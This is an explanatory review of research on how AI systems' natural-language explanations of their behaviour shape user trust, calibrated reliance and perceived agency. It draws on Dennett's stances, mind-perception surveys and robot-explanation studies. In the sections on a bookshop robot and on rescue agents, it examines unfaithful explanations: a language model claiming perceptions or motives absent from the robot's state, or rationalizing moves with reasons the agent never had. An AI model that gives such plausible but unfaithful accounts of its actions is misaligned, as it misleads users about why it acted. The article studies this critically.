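# How language-model explanations of AI behaviour affect user trust and perceived agency

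## What a machine's explanation is and what it means to see a mind in it

Many AI systems now explain their own behaviour in ordinary sentences, such as a chatbot's reasons for its answer, a coding agent's note on why it deleted a file, or a household robot's announcement that it is going to the kitchen. These sentences usually come from a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce more of it. Philosophers have asked what it means to explain something by a belief, psychologists have measured when people see a mind in a thing, and engineers have studied operators who trust an autopilot too much or too little. All three kinds of work bear on how people interpret a machine's explanation, though they use somewhat different terms.

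Take a hospital robot that stops halfway through a delivery, turns round and drives to its charger. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, use a similar scene to show how readily an onlooker makes up a story about what a robot believed and wanted, and they built a simulated robot whose language model can word one action in three styles. For the hospital robot, the three might run like this:

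- A mentalistic explanation cites beliefs, desires, intentions or other mental states: "I think my battery is low, and I want to charge before I finish the delivery."
- A teleological explanation cites the goal or function that the action serves: "The purpose of this trip is to keep the battery from running out during a delivery."
- A mechanistic explanation cites the physical or computational steps that produced the action: "The battery reading fell to 18 per cent, below the limit of 20, and the navigation program switched its target to the charger."

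The robot moves in exactly the same way each time. A nurse who hears the mentalistic sentence may infer that the robot keeps track of its charge, that it could be mistaken about it, and that it weighs one aim against another, so that telling it to hurry might change the outcome. She may go further and suppose that the robot dreads running flat, though nothing in its movement supports this. She learns from the teleological sentence why somebody would build a robot to do this, but not how it detects a low battery or whether the detection is working today. She can compare the number in the mechanistic sentence with the battery gauge and expect another trip the next time the charge drops below 20 per cent, provided she knows what a navigation program is and is interested enough to check.

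All three sentences leave out nearly everything that happened inside the machine, as explanations normally do. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed how people explain things to one another and found that they ask why one thing happened instead of another, pick one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and fit the answer to what they think the listener already believes. The nurse wants to know why the robot went to the charger instead of finishing its round, and a complete causal history would not help her.

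### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of what people do when they explain a machine by its beliefs. He imagines a chess player trying to predict a computer opponent's next move. From the physical stance, the player would work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is hopeless for predicting a chess move, but it works well for predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing. From the design stance, the player assumes that each part performs its function and follows the program through, without considering what the parts are made of. From the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as a rational agent with goals and information, and works out the best move for such an agent. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers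 to predict from the other two stances.

Pisaneschi and colleagues match mentalistic wording to the intentional stance, teleological wording to the design stance and mechanistic wording to the physical stance. The match is loose, because a battery limit of 20 per cent is a fact about the robot's program, and Dennett puts predictions from a program under the design stance. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) asked 106 people to choose between "mentalistic" and "mechanistic" descriptions of a humanoid robot. By "mechanistic" they meant the design stance, and their examples included malfunction and calibration. Comparing two experiments on mechanistic wording therefore requires reading the sentences each one used.

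The intentional stance is a method of prediction, so a person can adopt it without believing that the machine has a mind. Dennett writes that his definition "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that ascribing them helps someone explain and predict what the system does. Calling the beliefs an "information-store" instead would not change the predictions. People can also switch stances without contradicting themselves, taking the intentional stance to play against the computer and the physical stance to repair it. The nurse can likewise reason that the robot "wants to charge", predict that it will steer round a trolley in its path, and still believe that it doesn't really want anything.

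Dennett later complicated this with a stronger claim. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", since there is nothing more to believing than that. Adopting the stance is still a choice, but how well it predicts is an objective matter, and lasting success would settle whether the system has beliefs. Dennett denies that this makes a lectern a believer. One can correctly predict that it will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but everybody already knew it would not move. A thermostat comes slightly closer, with perhaps half a dozen belief-like states, but these specify so little about what they represent that they would be "about" water if the same device regulated the water in a tank.

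The charging robot is presumably some way above the thermostat. Even on the stronger claim, the nurse would be crediting it with beliefs only in the sense of a pattern that supports predictions, and she would have no grounds for attributing dread to it as well. The lectern example also suggests that a fair test of any mentalistic explanation is whether it lets the listener predict something she could not predict before.

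### Mind perception

In psychology, mind perception is the degree to which a person sees another entity as having mental capacities, such as thinking, planning or feeling pain. It describes the person's view of the entity, so researchers can measure it without deciding whether the entity has those capacities.

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) is the usual source for dividing perceived mind into two dimensions, experience and agency. The study collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, two at a time, on a single capacity or judgment. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and the sociable robot Kismet. The two dimensions accounted for almost all the variation across characters in 18 mental capacities. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, joy and six other capacities. Agency covered self-control, morality,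 memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. For an AI system, perceived agency is therefore how far users think it can plan, intend and act on its own, and perceived experience is how far they think it can feel.

People attach different moral judgments to agency and experience. Respondents' views on which character more deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience, while reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. So a user who comes to see more agency in a robot might blame it more without feeling any sorrier for it.

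People tend to attribute more agency than experience to machines. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited people at places such as community fairs, shops and a museum, and asked them about AI in general before they talked to a companion chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience.

Theriault and Young (2014) describe agency as "roughly analogous to the target of an intentional stance", which suggests that a robot that reports its plans should gain mostly in perceived agency. But Dennett's stance ascribes desires as well as beliefs, and the survey by Gray and colleagues placed desire under experience, with rage and pleasure. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, found that their American participants grouped "holding beliefs" with guilt and pride,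 far from remembering and seeing. They suspect that ordinary people take "beliefs" to mean moral or personal convictions. The finding may not carry over to a robot's "I believe the charger is free", which is a much weaker phrase than "holding beliefs", but it is a reason to doubt that listeners understand "I believe" in the minimal sense that philosophers give it.

Weisman and colleagues also found three dimensions: body (hunger, pain), heart (embarrassment, guilt) and mind (seeing, remembering, working toward a goal). They had asked each participant about 40 capacities of one character, whereas Gray and colleagues had asked about one capacity across many characters. When they used the older method, they found agency and experience again. The number of dimensions seems to depend partly on whether people are sorting beings or capacities. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception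 Really Are There?*, also found three, with agency split into two dimensions, one covering moral and mental regulation and the other covering perceiving, knowing and communicating. Under some conditions he found five. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) lists studies that found one, two and three. The split in agency matters for robots because a single agency score averages the ability to plan a route, which a delivery robot has, with the ability to tell right from wrong.

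Anthropomorphism includes every human characteristic that people project onto things, such as a face, a sex, a name or good manners. Marchesi and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a narrower concept. Someone can name a vacuum cleaner and apologise for kicking it without thinking that it plans anything. An engineer can also attribute a plan to a featureless grey box without finding it at all human. Some experiments do not separate the two concepts. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a short video for each of Dennett's stances. Their video for the intentional stance presented language models as potential companions, which added friendliness to agency, so either could explain a change in viewers' answers.

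### Trust, reliance and calibration

Seeing a mind in a machine is different from trusting or relying on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following the system's advice or ignoring it. Trust and reliance often diverge. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Some researchers prefer a definition closer to action. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, use "willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to another's actions, which Lee and See would class as an intention. Lee and See define trust as an attitude to keep it separate from workload and self-confidence, which also affect behaviour.

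Neither trust nor reliance shows whether a user is using a system well. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from the same AI system, which is right on 70 and wrong on 30. When they reject its advice, they give the opposite answer.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 70) | 65 | 49 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 30) | 5 | 21 |
| Total advice followed | 70 | 70 |
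| Correct final answers | 90 | 58 |

Ana and Ben both follow 70 per cent of the advice, and both might tick "5 out of 7" on a trust questionnaire. Ana can tell good advice from bad and scores higher than the system does alone. Ben follows right and wrong advice at the same rate, and would have scored 70 by agreeing with everything.

They differ in appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) name two ways of failing at this, and Ben does both. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis object to counting how often users agree with an AI system, because the count does not show when the users were right, and they excluded studies that measured only agreement from their review.

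Calibrated trust, the corresponding idea for attitudes, is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. Lee and See divide it into calibration, the overall match between trust and capability; resolution, how finely trust tracks differences in capability; and specificity, how far trust attaches to a particular part or aspect of the system. If Ben's trust matches his behaviour, its overall level is perfect, at 70 per cent for a system that is right 70 per cent of the time, but it has no resolution. A single trust rating at the end of an experiment cannot detect this lack of resolution, yet *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much of the research still measures trust that way.

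On a stricter definition, trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces this definition to research on automation. It matters for explanations because a user might trust a good system only because its sentences sound assured. That user has the right level of trust by luck, and would trust a bad system just as much if it wrote in the same style.

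### Kinds of explanation, and whether they are true

Users of language models see four kinds of explanations, which differ in when a model writes them and how directly that model is involved in the decision.

- A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model produces before its answer. If such a model chose the hospital robot's destinations, its trace might include a comparison of the remaining charge with the distance to the ward.
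- A summary of a trace is a shorter version for the user, often from a second model. It can lose or distort things that were in the trace, and it inherits whatever the trace left out.
- A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer or action, possibly from a different model. The nurse asks why the robot turned back, and a model composes a reply on the spot.
- A language model can also give an account of another system's actions. Ordinary route-planning software picks the charger, and the model turns a log or a few status readings into a sentence. The sentence may well begin with "I", although the program that writes it did not make the choice.

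The last two can overlap, since an account of another system may also come after the event. In every case the reader sees a fluent sentence and usually has no sign of which kind of explanation it is.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports the factors that produced the behaviour, and plausible to the degree that it makes sense to the person who hears it. All explanations leave some causes out, so a faithful one need not be complete, but every cause it gives must have contributed to the behaviour. Suppose the hospital robot turned back because sunlight on a sensor made the corridor register as blocked. "I wanted to charge" would then be plausible but unfaithful, and the true explanation might sound to the nurse like a feeble excuse.

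Two outputs from Pisaneschi and colleagues' robot show the gap between an explanation and the system it describes. When a user said the robot looked dirty and told it to go to the sink, the language model replied that the robot seemed to be "in need of a quick wash". The robot's store of beliefs has categories for its identity, capabilities, position, known locations, navigation and the user's intent, but none for dirt. The other output is in the mechanistic style and looks like a raw velocity command, but the numbers in its speed fields are the map coordinates of the bookshelf the robot was heading for. Read literally, the command would send the robot backwards. Whether an explanation uses technical or mental wording therefore does not determine whether it is faithful.

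People who design and study these systems disagree about which explanations users should get. Some think machines should explain their behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, because people already understand and predict behaviour that way. Others object that this language overstates what the machines are and leads users to expect abilities or feelings the machines do not have. Still others think the wording is secondary and users mainly need explanations they can check.

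## How a language model turns a system's actions into an explanation

When a language model explains a robot's action, how much of the explanation is about the robot depends largely on the information the model is given. Engineers usually supply either a record of the robot's internal state or a summary of its observable behaviour. Without either, the model can still write a good explanation of why a sensible person would have acted that way, and the earliest work on such explanations aimed for something similar.

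### Explaining a move as if a human had made it

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed explaining a program's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". They argued that people often do not know why they did something and make up a plausible reason when pressed, yet listeners still learn something from it. A program could likewise give a less accurate explanation that is quicker to produce and uses ordinary words. An accurate explanation of a typical game-playing program's choice might be that "the action had the highest Q value given this state", but few people outside the field could use that. The Q value is the program's estimate of future reward.

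Researchers tested whether a neural network could explain moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river of floating logs. Twelve people thought aloud as they played, which produced 225 moves with stated reasons. The researchers turned these into rules for generating more examples, and trained the network to translate a board position and a move into a sentence. It produced the right kind of sentence 69 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the map, while always giving the most common kind would have been right 17 to 20 per cent of the time. Then 53 people watched three robots do the same task in the same way. One gave reasons, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. Most people ranked the robot that gave reasons highest, and one participant wrote that "He felt like a friend rather than a robot."

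In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 explained moves from 60 players and trained two versions of the network. One version received only a 7-by-7 window around the frog, which was all a learning program needed to play well. The other received the whole board and produced longer sentences with more about what lay ahead. Of the 65 people who compared the two styles, 48 said the whole-board style gave them more confidence in the agent's ability, and 15 chose the other.

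The more popular explanations often referred to long-term planning as the reason for a move. But a program that had learned to play from only a small window of the board could not have planned around the rest, so these explanations could include considerations that such a program never had. The moves in the videos came from human players, so participants were judging an "agent's" ability from sentences that a separate network had attached to those players' moves. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales "don't literally expose the inner workings" of a system and that some users will need other explanations as well.

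Current language models have already learned from a vast number of human explanations, so developers don't need to collect 2,000 more. The engineering problem is now mostly to stop the model from giving the reason a person would have had for an action when the system's action had a different cause.

### From logged state to a sentence

Pisaneschi and colleagues start from a record of what the robot's software contains. Their robot is a simulated TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled base with no face or arms, which drives around a bookshop and a small house. Its software follows the belief-desire-intention design, an established way of organising a program's information under those three headings. They treat the headings as bookkeeping and do not claim that the robot has mental states. Each entry has a fixed form:

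- A belief has a category, a content, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a source. The possible sources are the system itself, its configuration, odometry (an estimate of position from the robot's own movement), the navigation software and the user's input.
- A desire has a name, a state to bring about, a priority and an origin, such as a user's command.
- An intention has an action, the details of that action, and a status. There are only two actions, moving and chatting.

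Suppose a user tells the robot to go to the wellness bookshelf. The store would then contain something like a belief that the robot is at (−0.72, −0.62), with confidence 0.95 and odometry as its source; a desire to be at the bookshelf, with the user's command as its origin; and an intention to move to (−1.56, −1.59), with the status "under way". The current version turns a desire directly into an intention whenever a suitable action exists, so a reply that begins "I intend" doesn't mean that the program weighed this aim against another.

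A language model chooses whether the robot moves or chats and fills in the details. Standard navigation software then drives the robot. Llama 3.2, a three-billion-parameter model that runs on a single desktop graphics card, writes replies in a mentalistic (also called "agentive" in the paper), teleological or mechanistic style. At each step, the system logs the triggering event, beliefs, desires, intention and action, so a researcher can later compare a reply with the system's state at that step.

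The paper describes the robot's behaviour as constant across the three styles. However, the model that chooses the robot's actions receives the current style as an input, so changing the style could change where the robot goes. Researchers can avoid this by recording one journey and pairing the same video with three sets of replies, as the paper proposes to do for its test material.

Pisaneschi and colleagues built this platform and published sample dialogues from it. They report no experiment with human participants, so the dialogues are evidence of what a small language model writes when it has a store of beliefs to work from, but not of how people interpret what it writes.

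### Checking the replies against the stored state

The dialogues appear without their log entries, so a reader can check whether the store holds the kind of information in each claim and whether the coordinates agree with one another, but not whether the robot had a confidence of 0.95 at that moment. Even these limited checks distinguish the replies from one another quite well.

| Style | Fragment of the reply | What the stored state supports |
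|---|---|---|
| Mentalistic | "95 % confident in this, based on my odometry" | All of it: a belief has fields for position, confidence and source |
| Mentalistic | "the cozy spot where I can rest and recharge" | A place with the label "bed" and a command to go there; nothing about comfort or rest |
| Mentalistic | "I'm noticing the tv is directly in front of me" | The television's coordinates; no camera among the sources |
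| Mentalistic | "in need of a quick wash" | The user's remark about dirt; no reading of the robot's own |
| Teleological | "relocate to the bed, as instructed by the user" | All of it: the target and the origin of the desire |
| Teleological | "facilitating user interaction and entertainment" | A command to go to the television; no such purpose |
| Mechanistic | "I am currently at coordinates (0.11, 3.54)" | All of it: a belief about position |
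| Mechanistic | "linear.x=-1.56, linear.y=-1.59" | The coordinates of the target, in fields meant for speed |

The two replies about the bed answer the same command. The teleological one correctly attributes the trip to the user's request. The mentalistic one leaves out the user and gives the robot a motive of its own, with a hint that it enjoys comfort. The store has a field for where a desire came from, and the mentalistic reply contradicts what that field should contain, so it does more than put a stored desire into friendly words.

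"Noticing" the television is a subtler case. Going by coordinates elsewhere in the dialogues, the television is about seven metres from the bed. The software could work out the television's direction from the map, so "directly in front" might be correct. But "noticing" suggests that the robot saw it, and a user who believed that might expect the robot to stop if somebody moved the television.

The reply about the wash is easier to excuse, because user input is a permitted source of belief and the robot could properly have repeated that the user thinks it looks dirty. Instead, the reply opens with "I notice" and presents the user's opinion as the robot's own observation. When the user then lets the robot pick a destination, it chooses the table because "it might be interesting to see what's on it", although again its sources of belief don't include a camera.

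The mechanistic replies look like instrument readings, but some contain errors that a non-engineer would struggle to spot. On the way to the bed, one reply gives the bed's coordinates as the current odometry reading, then uses one coordinate as a speed, as in the bookshelf command. When the user asks for its goal, the robot gives a pair of coordinates, then repeats the same pair as its position. This probably happens because the navigation software calculates the speeds and the belief store has no category for them. The mechanistic style calls for low-level numbers, and the numbers the model had were coordinates.

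The styles also differ in the information they give. When asked for its position, the robot gives almost the same plain sentence in the teleological and mechanistic styles, but several mentalistic replies also state how confident it is and on what basis. Someone who trusted the mentalistic robot more might be responding to the confidence figure ("95 %") rather than to the phrase "I believe". The experiment will need to give the same information in all three styles.

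In one exchange, a user who likes Tolkien asks for similar books, and the robot heads for the fantasy shelf, explaining that it seems "the most fitting destination". This is probably close to the real reason, since a language model chose the destination. But the link between Tolkien and fantasy comes from that model's training, not from the robot's stored list of places. When a language model helps make the decision, even a complete log of the robot's beliefs, desires and intentions doesn't contain everything that produced the action.

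### Other logs, and explanations for particular users

Other systems divide the work in a similar way. In *ChatBDI*, which Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025) sum up as "Think BDI, Talk LLM", a belief-desire-intention program does the reasoning, and a language model, which in their view has no goals or intentions, only supplies the language. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) draws on a structured knowledge base. Some engineers use a behaviour tree, a branching plan of a robot's tasks and the conditions for each. However, *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) cites a user study in which people found generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than fill-in-the-blank templates.

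A template gives everyone the same answer, but a nurse who has worked with a robot for months needs a different answer from a new colleague. In *Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs*, Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues worked with a robot that patrols a hospital's geriatric unit and alerts nurses by phone when, for example, a frail patient is standing alone. If a nurse asks why no alert came, one call to a language model summarises the last five minutes of the robot's log, and another identifies the topic so that the system can fetch the rules that the developers wrote for it. A third call summarises what this nurse has asked and done before, and a fourth combines everything into an answer. In tests using simulated questions and two months of real logs, a newcomer got a full account, a regular user got a short one, and a user returning from a month's holiday got the detail again, with a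 reminder of earlier conversations.

In a follow-up, *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) made the memory explicit. After each explanation, the system lists what the user should have learned, such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles", with the date. It estimates the chance that the user still remembers an item as P = e^(−λt), where t is the time since that date and λ sets how fast people forget. With λ at 0.02 a day, the estimate is 87 per cent after a week and 55 per cent after 30 days. The best version first writes a complete explanation, then looks for related items in the memory, and shortens the text only if it finds some. A week after a topic had come up, explanations of it were 39 per cent shorter, compared with 2.5 per cent for topics new to the user. When the system skipped the search and passed the whole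 memory to the model, even explanations of new topics shrank by 38 per cent, which would have left out details those users had not yet been told.

Gebellí and colleagues instruct the model to answer "as if you were the robot". The explanations use "I" because a designer chose it in one line of the prompt, and it could be removed just as easily. The researchers read a tenth of the explanations and found them truthful, which they attributed to giving the model a short text with only the causes and circumstances needed for the answer. Neither study tested what nurses understood from the explanations, and the memory records only what the robot explained.

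### From observed behaviour alone

Many systems keep no beliefs that a language model could report. A neural network that has learned to act by trial and error contains millions of numbers, and none of them carries a label such as "goal". Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, deal with this by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's behaviour and that people can read. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, developed the method further and tested it in three simulated environments instead of one. The method has three steps:

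1. Fit a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, so that its actions match the agent's as often as possible. In the 2025 version, the training also includes situations that the tree's own choices lead to, so someone must be able to run the agent and not just watch it.
2. For the action in question, follow the tree from the top to the action it ends in, and write down the answer at each branch.
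3. Turn those answers into plain sentences and give them to a language model, with a description of the task and a few sample explanations.

The main test was a simulated search and rescue across 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic treats the victims. Suppose the engineer moves east, towards both some rubble and an unexplored room. If most of the conditions on the path through the tree are about rubble, the language model can infer that the engineer is on its way to clear some. If they are all about which rooms are unexplored, the engineer is probably exploring and ignoring the rubble for now. The tree contains only conditions and actions, so the language model has to infer any purpose it gives in the explanation from the conditions that were checked.

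The researchers wrote the agents' strategies by hand for this test, so they knew the true reason for every move. The hardest cases were moves that an exploring engineer and a rubble-clearing one would both make. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, identified the strategy in 90 per cent of these cases if it had the path. It never did so when it had examples of the agent's past moves instead, or when it had no information about the agent's behaviour. Each figure is based on only 20 explanations, but the pattern is clear enough. Without the path, GPT-4 explained the move as a good rescuer's move, whatever the agent was doing. Ehsan and colleagues had aimed to produce explanations of this sort, which were the main source of error in this test.

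The surrogate introduces its own errors. The trees chose the same action as the agent between 83 and 100 per cent of the time in the rescue task, 78 per cent in Pacman and 75 per cent in a simple navigation game. The system explains an action only when the tree and the agent agree on it. This removes the obvious failures, but the tree can still choose the same action for a different reason. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues wrote only that the path contains rules that the agent "may have reasoned with". In 2025 they accepted that nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the agent's real process, and argued that it need only be faithful enough to be useful.

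*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) infers purposes from behaviour without a language model. An analyst lists desires the agent might have, such as stopping at a stop sign, and the method uses past behaviour to estimate how likely the agent is to fulfil each one from its current situation. That probability is the agent's "intention", but it doesn't separate the agent's choices from the conditions it acts in. A car that brakes for the sign only 60 per cent of the time, but always stops when it brakes, has an intention of 0.6. So does a car that always brakes but slides past the sign on ice 40 per cent of the time. Montese therefore adds a "potential intention", the highest probability the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. This is 1 for the first car, but still 0.6 for the second because it already brakes every time.

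### Whether the explanations helped people predict

In the 2023 study, 32 people chose the more helpful of two explanations. They preferred the language model's version to a template that listed the conditions on the path, and showed no preference for a human expert's version over the model's. Five other people could also ask the model questions in a chat window. They mostly found this useful when the agent behaved oddly, such as when it explored every room before helping anyone.

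The 2025 study measured understanding more directly, by asking 29 participants, mostly students, to predict an agent's next action. Each participant watched the agent move and made a prediction, then read an explanation and predicted again. Their predictions were significantly more accurate with explanations based on the path than with no explanation, the template, or explanations based on examples of past moves. Accuracy was not significantly different between path-based explanations and a human expert's, but this comparison depended on only 16 pairs of answers in which one was right and the other wrong.

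Prediction is a sensible test, and close to the one suggested by Dennett's lectern example, but it was fairly easy here. An explanation that includes the particular unexplored room the medic is heading for nearly reveals the medic's next step, and participants were told to base their prediction on the explanation. They could do well by using the stated destination without understanding the agent's strategy. The result does show that the path-based explanations contained some true and useful information about the agent, which fluent wording alone doesn't guarantee.

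Participants liked the explanations based on past moves about as much as the path-based ones, even though they predicted less well with them. In interviews, some said they had realised that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but had still rated it as highly or higher because it could have been true of another agent. The instructions had warned all participants that explanations might be wrong and asked them to mark any errors, but the errors they marked were not significantly related to the actual errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers must keep false statements out of explanations because they cannot count on users to catch them.

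## The case for explaining machines by their beliefs and goals

A developer who keeps false statements out of an explanation must still choose which true ones to include. A robot's log may contain dozens of facts about a single turn in a corridor, and the explanation could describe sensor thresholds or what the robot was trying to do. Miller reports a 2017 argument by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, which starts from the claim that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents. They argue that users will therefore expect an agent's explanation to use the concepts people use to explain one another, such as beliefs, desires and intentions.

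Miller argues that researchers in his own field, explainable AI, mostly rely on their intuitions about what a good explanation is, and that the experts who understand a decision-making program best are badly placed to judge what helps everybody else. He surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy to give researchers a better starting point. Those publications are mainly about how people explain events and each other, so applying them to machines is an inference that depends heavily on de Graaf and Malle being right about what users expect.

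### Reasons, causal histories and enabling factors

In Malle's account of everyday explanation, which Miller sets out, people first ask whether the behaviour was intentional. If a hospital porter slips on a wet floor, people look only for a cause. If he acts on purpose, they can explain his action in three ways. Suppose he takes a patient to the operating theatre through the basement instead of the main lift, and a delivery robot takes the same route an hour later.

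| Kind of explanation | The porter | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reason: the beliefs, desires or values in light of which he acted | He thought the lift was out of order and wanted to arrive by nine | It had a fault notice for the lift and a delivery due at ten |
| Causal history: the background to those reasons | He trained in a hospital where the lifts kept breaking down | Its developers tuned the route planner in a building with unreliable lifts |
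| Enabling factor: what allowed the action to succeed | His pass opens the basement doors | The basement doors open at its radio signal |

Only the reason shows why the route made sense to the porter, and it does so even if the lift was working all along. A supervisor who hears it knows what to tell him next time and can predict that he will look for another way if the basement is locked. Miller illustrates this with Romeo, who would climb a wall or knock it down to reach Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn towards a magnet would stop at the wall.

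The strongest argument for telling users a machine's goals is that it helps them predict what the machine will do in new situations. Someone who knows that a robot has a delivery to make by ten can anticipate what it will do in corridors where she has never seen it, without learning anything about its route planner. The argument assumes that the robot adapts. If it can only follow a fixed route, it will stop at a locked door, and a user who has heard about its goal will wrongly expect it to find another way.

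The view also doesn't require beliefs and desires to be what really drives behaviour, even in people. Miller notes that psychologists treat them as the concepts people use to model and predict each other, whether or not they are the true causes. Malle's scheme can include facts about design and training as causal histories. According to Miller, causal histories can make a person look less rational and less in control, because they explain a choice without giving the person's reason for it. A developer could perhaps use them to play down a robot's agency.

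Philosophers disagree about whether a machine-learning system has reasons. Zerilli, and Baum and colleagues, have defended the view that explainable-AI methods reveal a model's reasons for its classifications. Graff replies in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that neither of the two main families of theories about reason explanations, causal or dispositional theories and interpretative theories, applies to these methods. If Graff is right, users might still expect reasons, as de Graaf and Malle predict, but these methods could not supply them. A robot whose program stores explicit beliefs and goals is a different case, because an explanation can at least report those beliefs and goals.

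### Judging an explanation by what the listener understands

A true reason can still mislead a listener who makes wrong assumptions about what it leaves out. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) therefore judge an explanation by the mental model the listener forms from it. The explanation succeeds if this model is coherent, meaning the system's other behaviour does not contradict it. Jacovi and colleagues regard explanation as a process with several rounds, because a listener who finds a contradiction can ask again and adjust the model.

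Their main example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50. The car was doing 50 when it hit a hidden bump, left the road and struck the wall. A complete explanation has four parts:

- The internal representation is how the system takes the world to be. The software represented the limit as 50 and had a rule to stay within the limit.
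- The representation causes are the things that produced that representation, namely the sign, the camera and the debris.
- The external causes affected the outcome without affecting the representation. The software would have misread the sign with or without the bump.
- The contrast case is what happens when one of the causes is different. Last week, with a clean camera, the car drove the same road at 20 and arrived safely.

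Jacovi and colleagues argue that when part of an explanation is missing, listeners tend to guess it. A passenger who hears only that the car "thought the limit was 50" might conclude that it can't read signs, and then be surprised when it obeys the next one. A model's explanations of its own output often have this gap, because they give the internal representation without its causes or a contrast. In another of their examples, a program classes a cat as a carnivore "because it has whiskers". The listener assumes that the program found the whiskers in the photograph, when it may have mistaken blades of grass for them. The framework therefore supports explaining machines by something like their beliefs, but implies that "I believed X" is rarely a sufficient explanation.

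Explaining AI systems by their beliefs and goals could encourage people to see a mind where there is none. Jacovi and colleagues accept that this bias can make explanations less useful, but argue that people attribute internal representations to AI systems anyway. They cite a 2021 study by Ehsan and others in which both computer-science students and non-experts read human-like thinking into AI explanations, even when these contained no information about why the AI had made its decisions. They conclude that explanations should be designed with this attribution in mind, "either to suppress this bias, or to clarify it". Designers can adapt the system to what people assume about it, tell users what it can actually do, or try to remove the impression of a mind altogether. Jacovi and colleagues take no position on whether the attribution is philosophically correct.

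This is a good answer to the objection that words like "believe" are wrong only because machines have no beliefs. It is a weaker answer to the objection that such words make the illusion worse, since Ehsan's study also found a stronger effect when the explanation was in natural language. One of the three remedies, removing the impression of a mind, is also what critics of mentalistic explanations want.

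Defining success by coherence also has a drawback, because a false explanation can go unnoticed for a long time. Jacovi and colleagues consider faithfulness useful but not necessary, partly because explanations probably can't be both completely faithful and readable. The hospital robot turned back because sunlight on a sensor made the corridor register as blocked. If it explains that it wanted to charge, the nurse's mental model stays coherent until she sees it turn back with a full battery, which might take months in a dark building. Jacovi and colleagues say that society or regulators should decide how long to search for contradictions before accepting an explanation.

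### What people expect and prefer to hear

Users seem to expect reasons from robots. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots and asked them to write the explanations they would expect from a household robot for ten chores. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a single arm with a gripper, scores about 10 out of 100 for human-like appearance. Nao, a small humanoid, scores 46, and Nadine, which could pass for a person in a photograph, scores 97. The researchers classed 64 per cent of the explanations as anthropomorphic for the Toyota robot, 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for Nadine. Human likeness made a small difference (a correlation of 0.18), but most explanations were anthropomorphic even for the least human-like robot.

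These percentages depend on a broad definition. Kopecka and Such counted an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could think, want, perceive, feel or choose, even if it contained no mental words. "The fridge was empty" counts because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" counts as a desire. An explanation that the robot's sensors had been triggered does not count. So the result shows that people expect a robot to mention its circumstances and aims, as de Graaf and Malle predicted, but it doesn't show that they expect the words "I believe" or "I want". Feelings appeared in only four of the 1,800 explanations, so participants expected the robots to show some agency but almost no experience.

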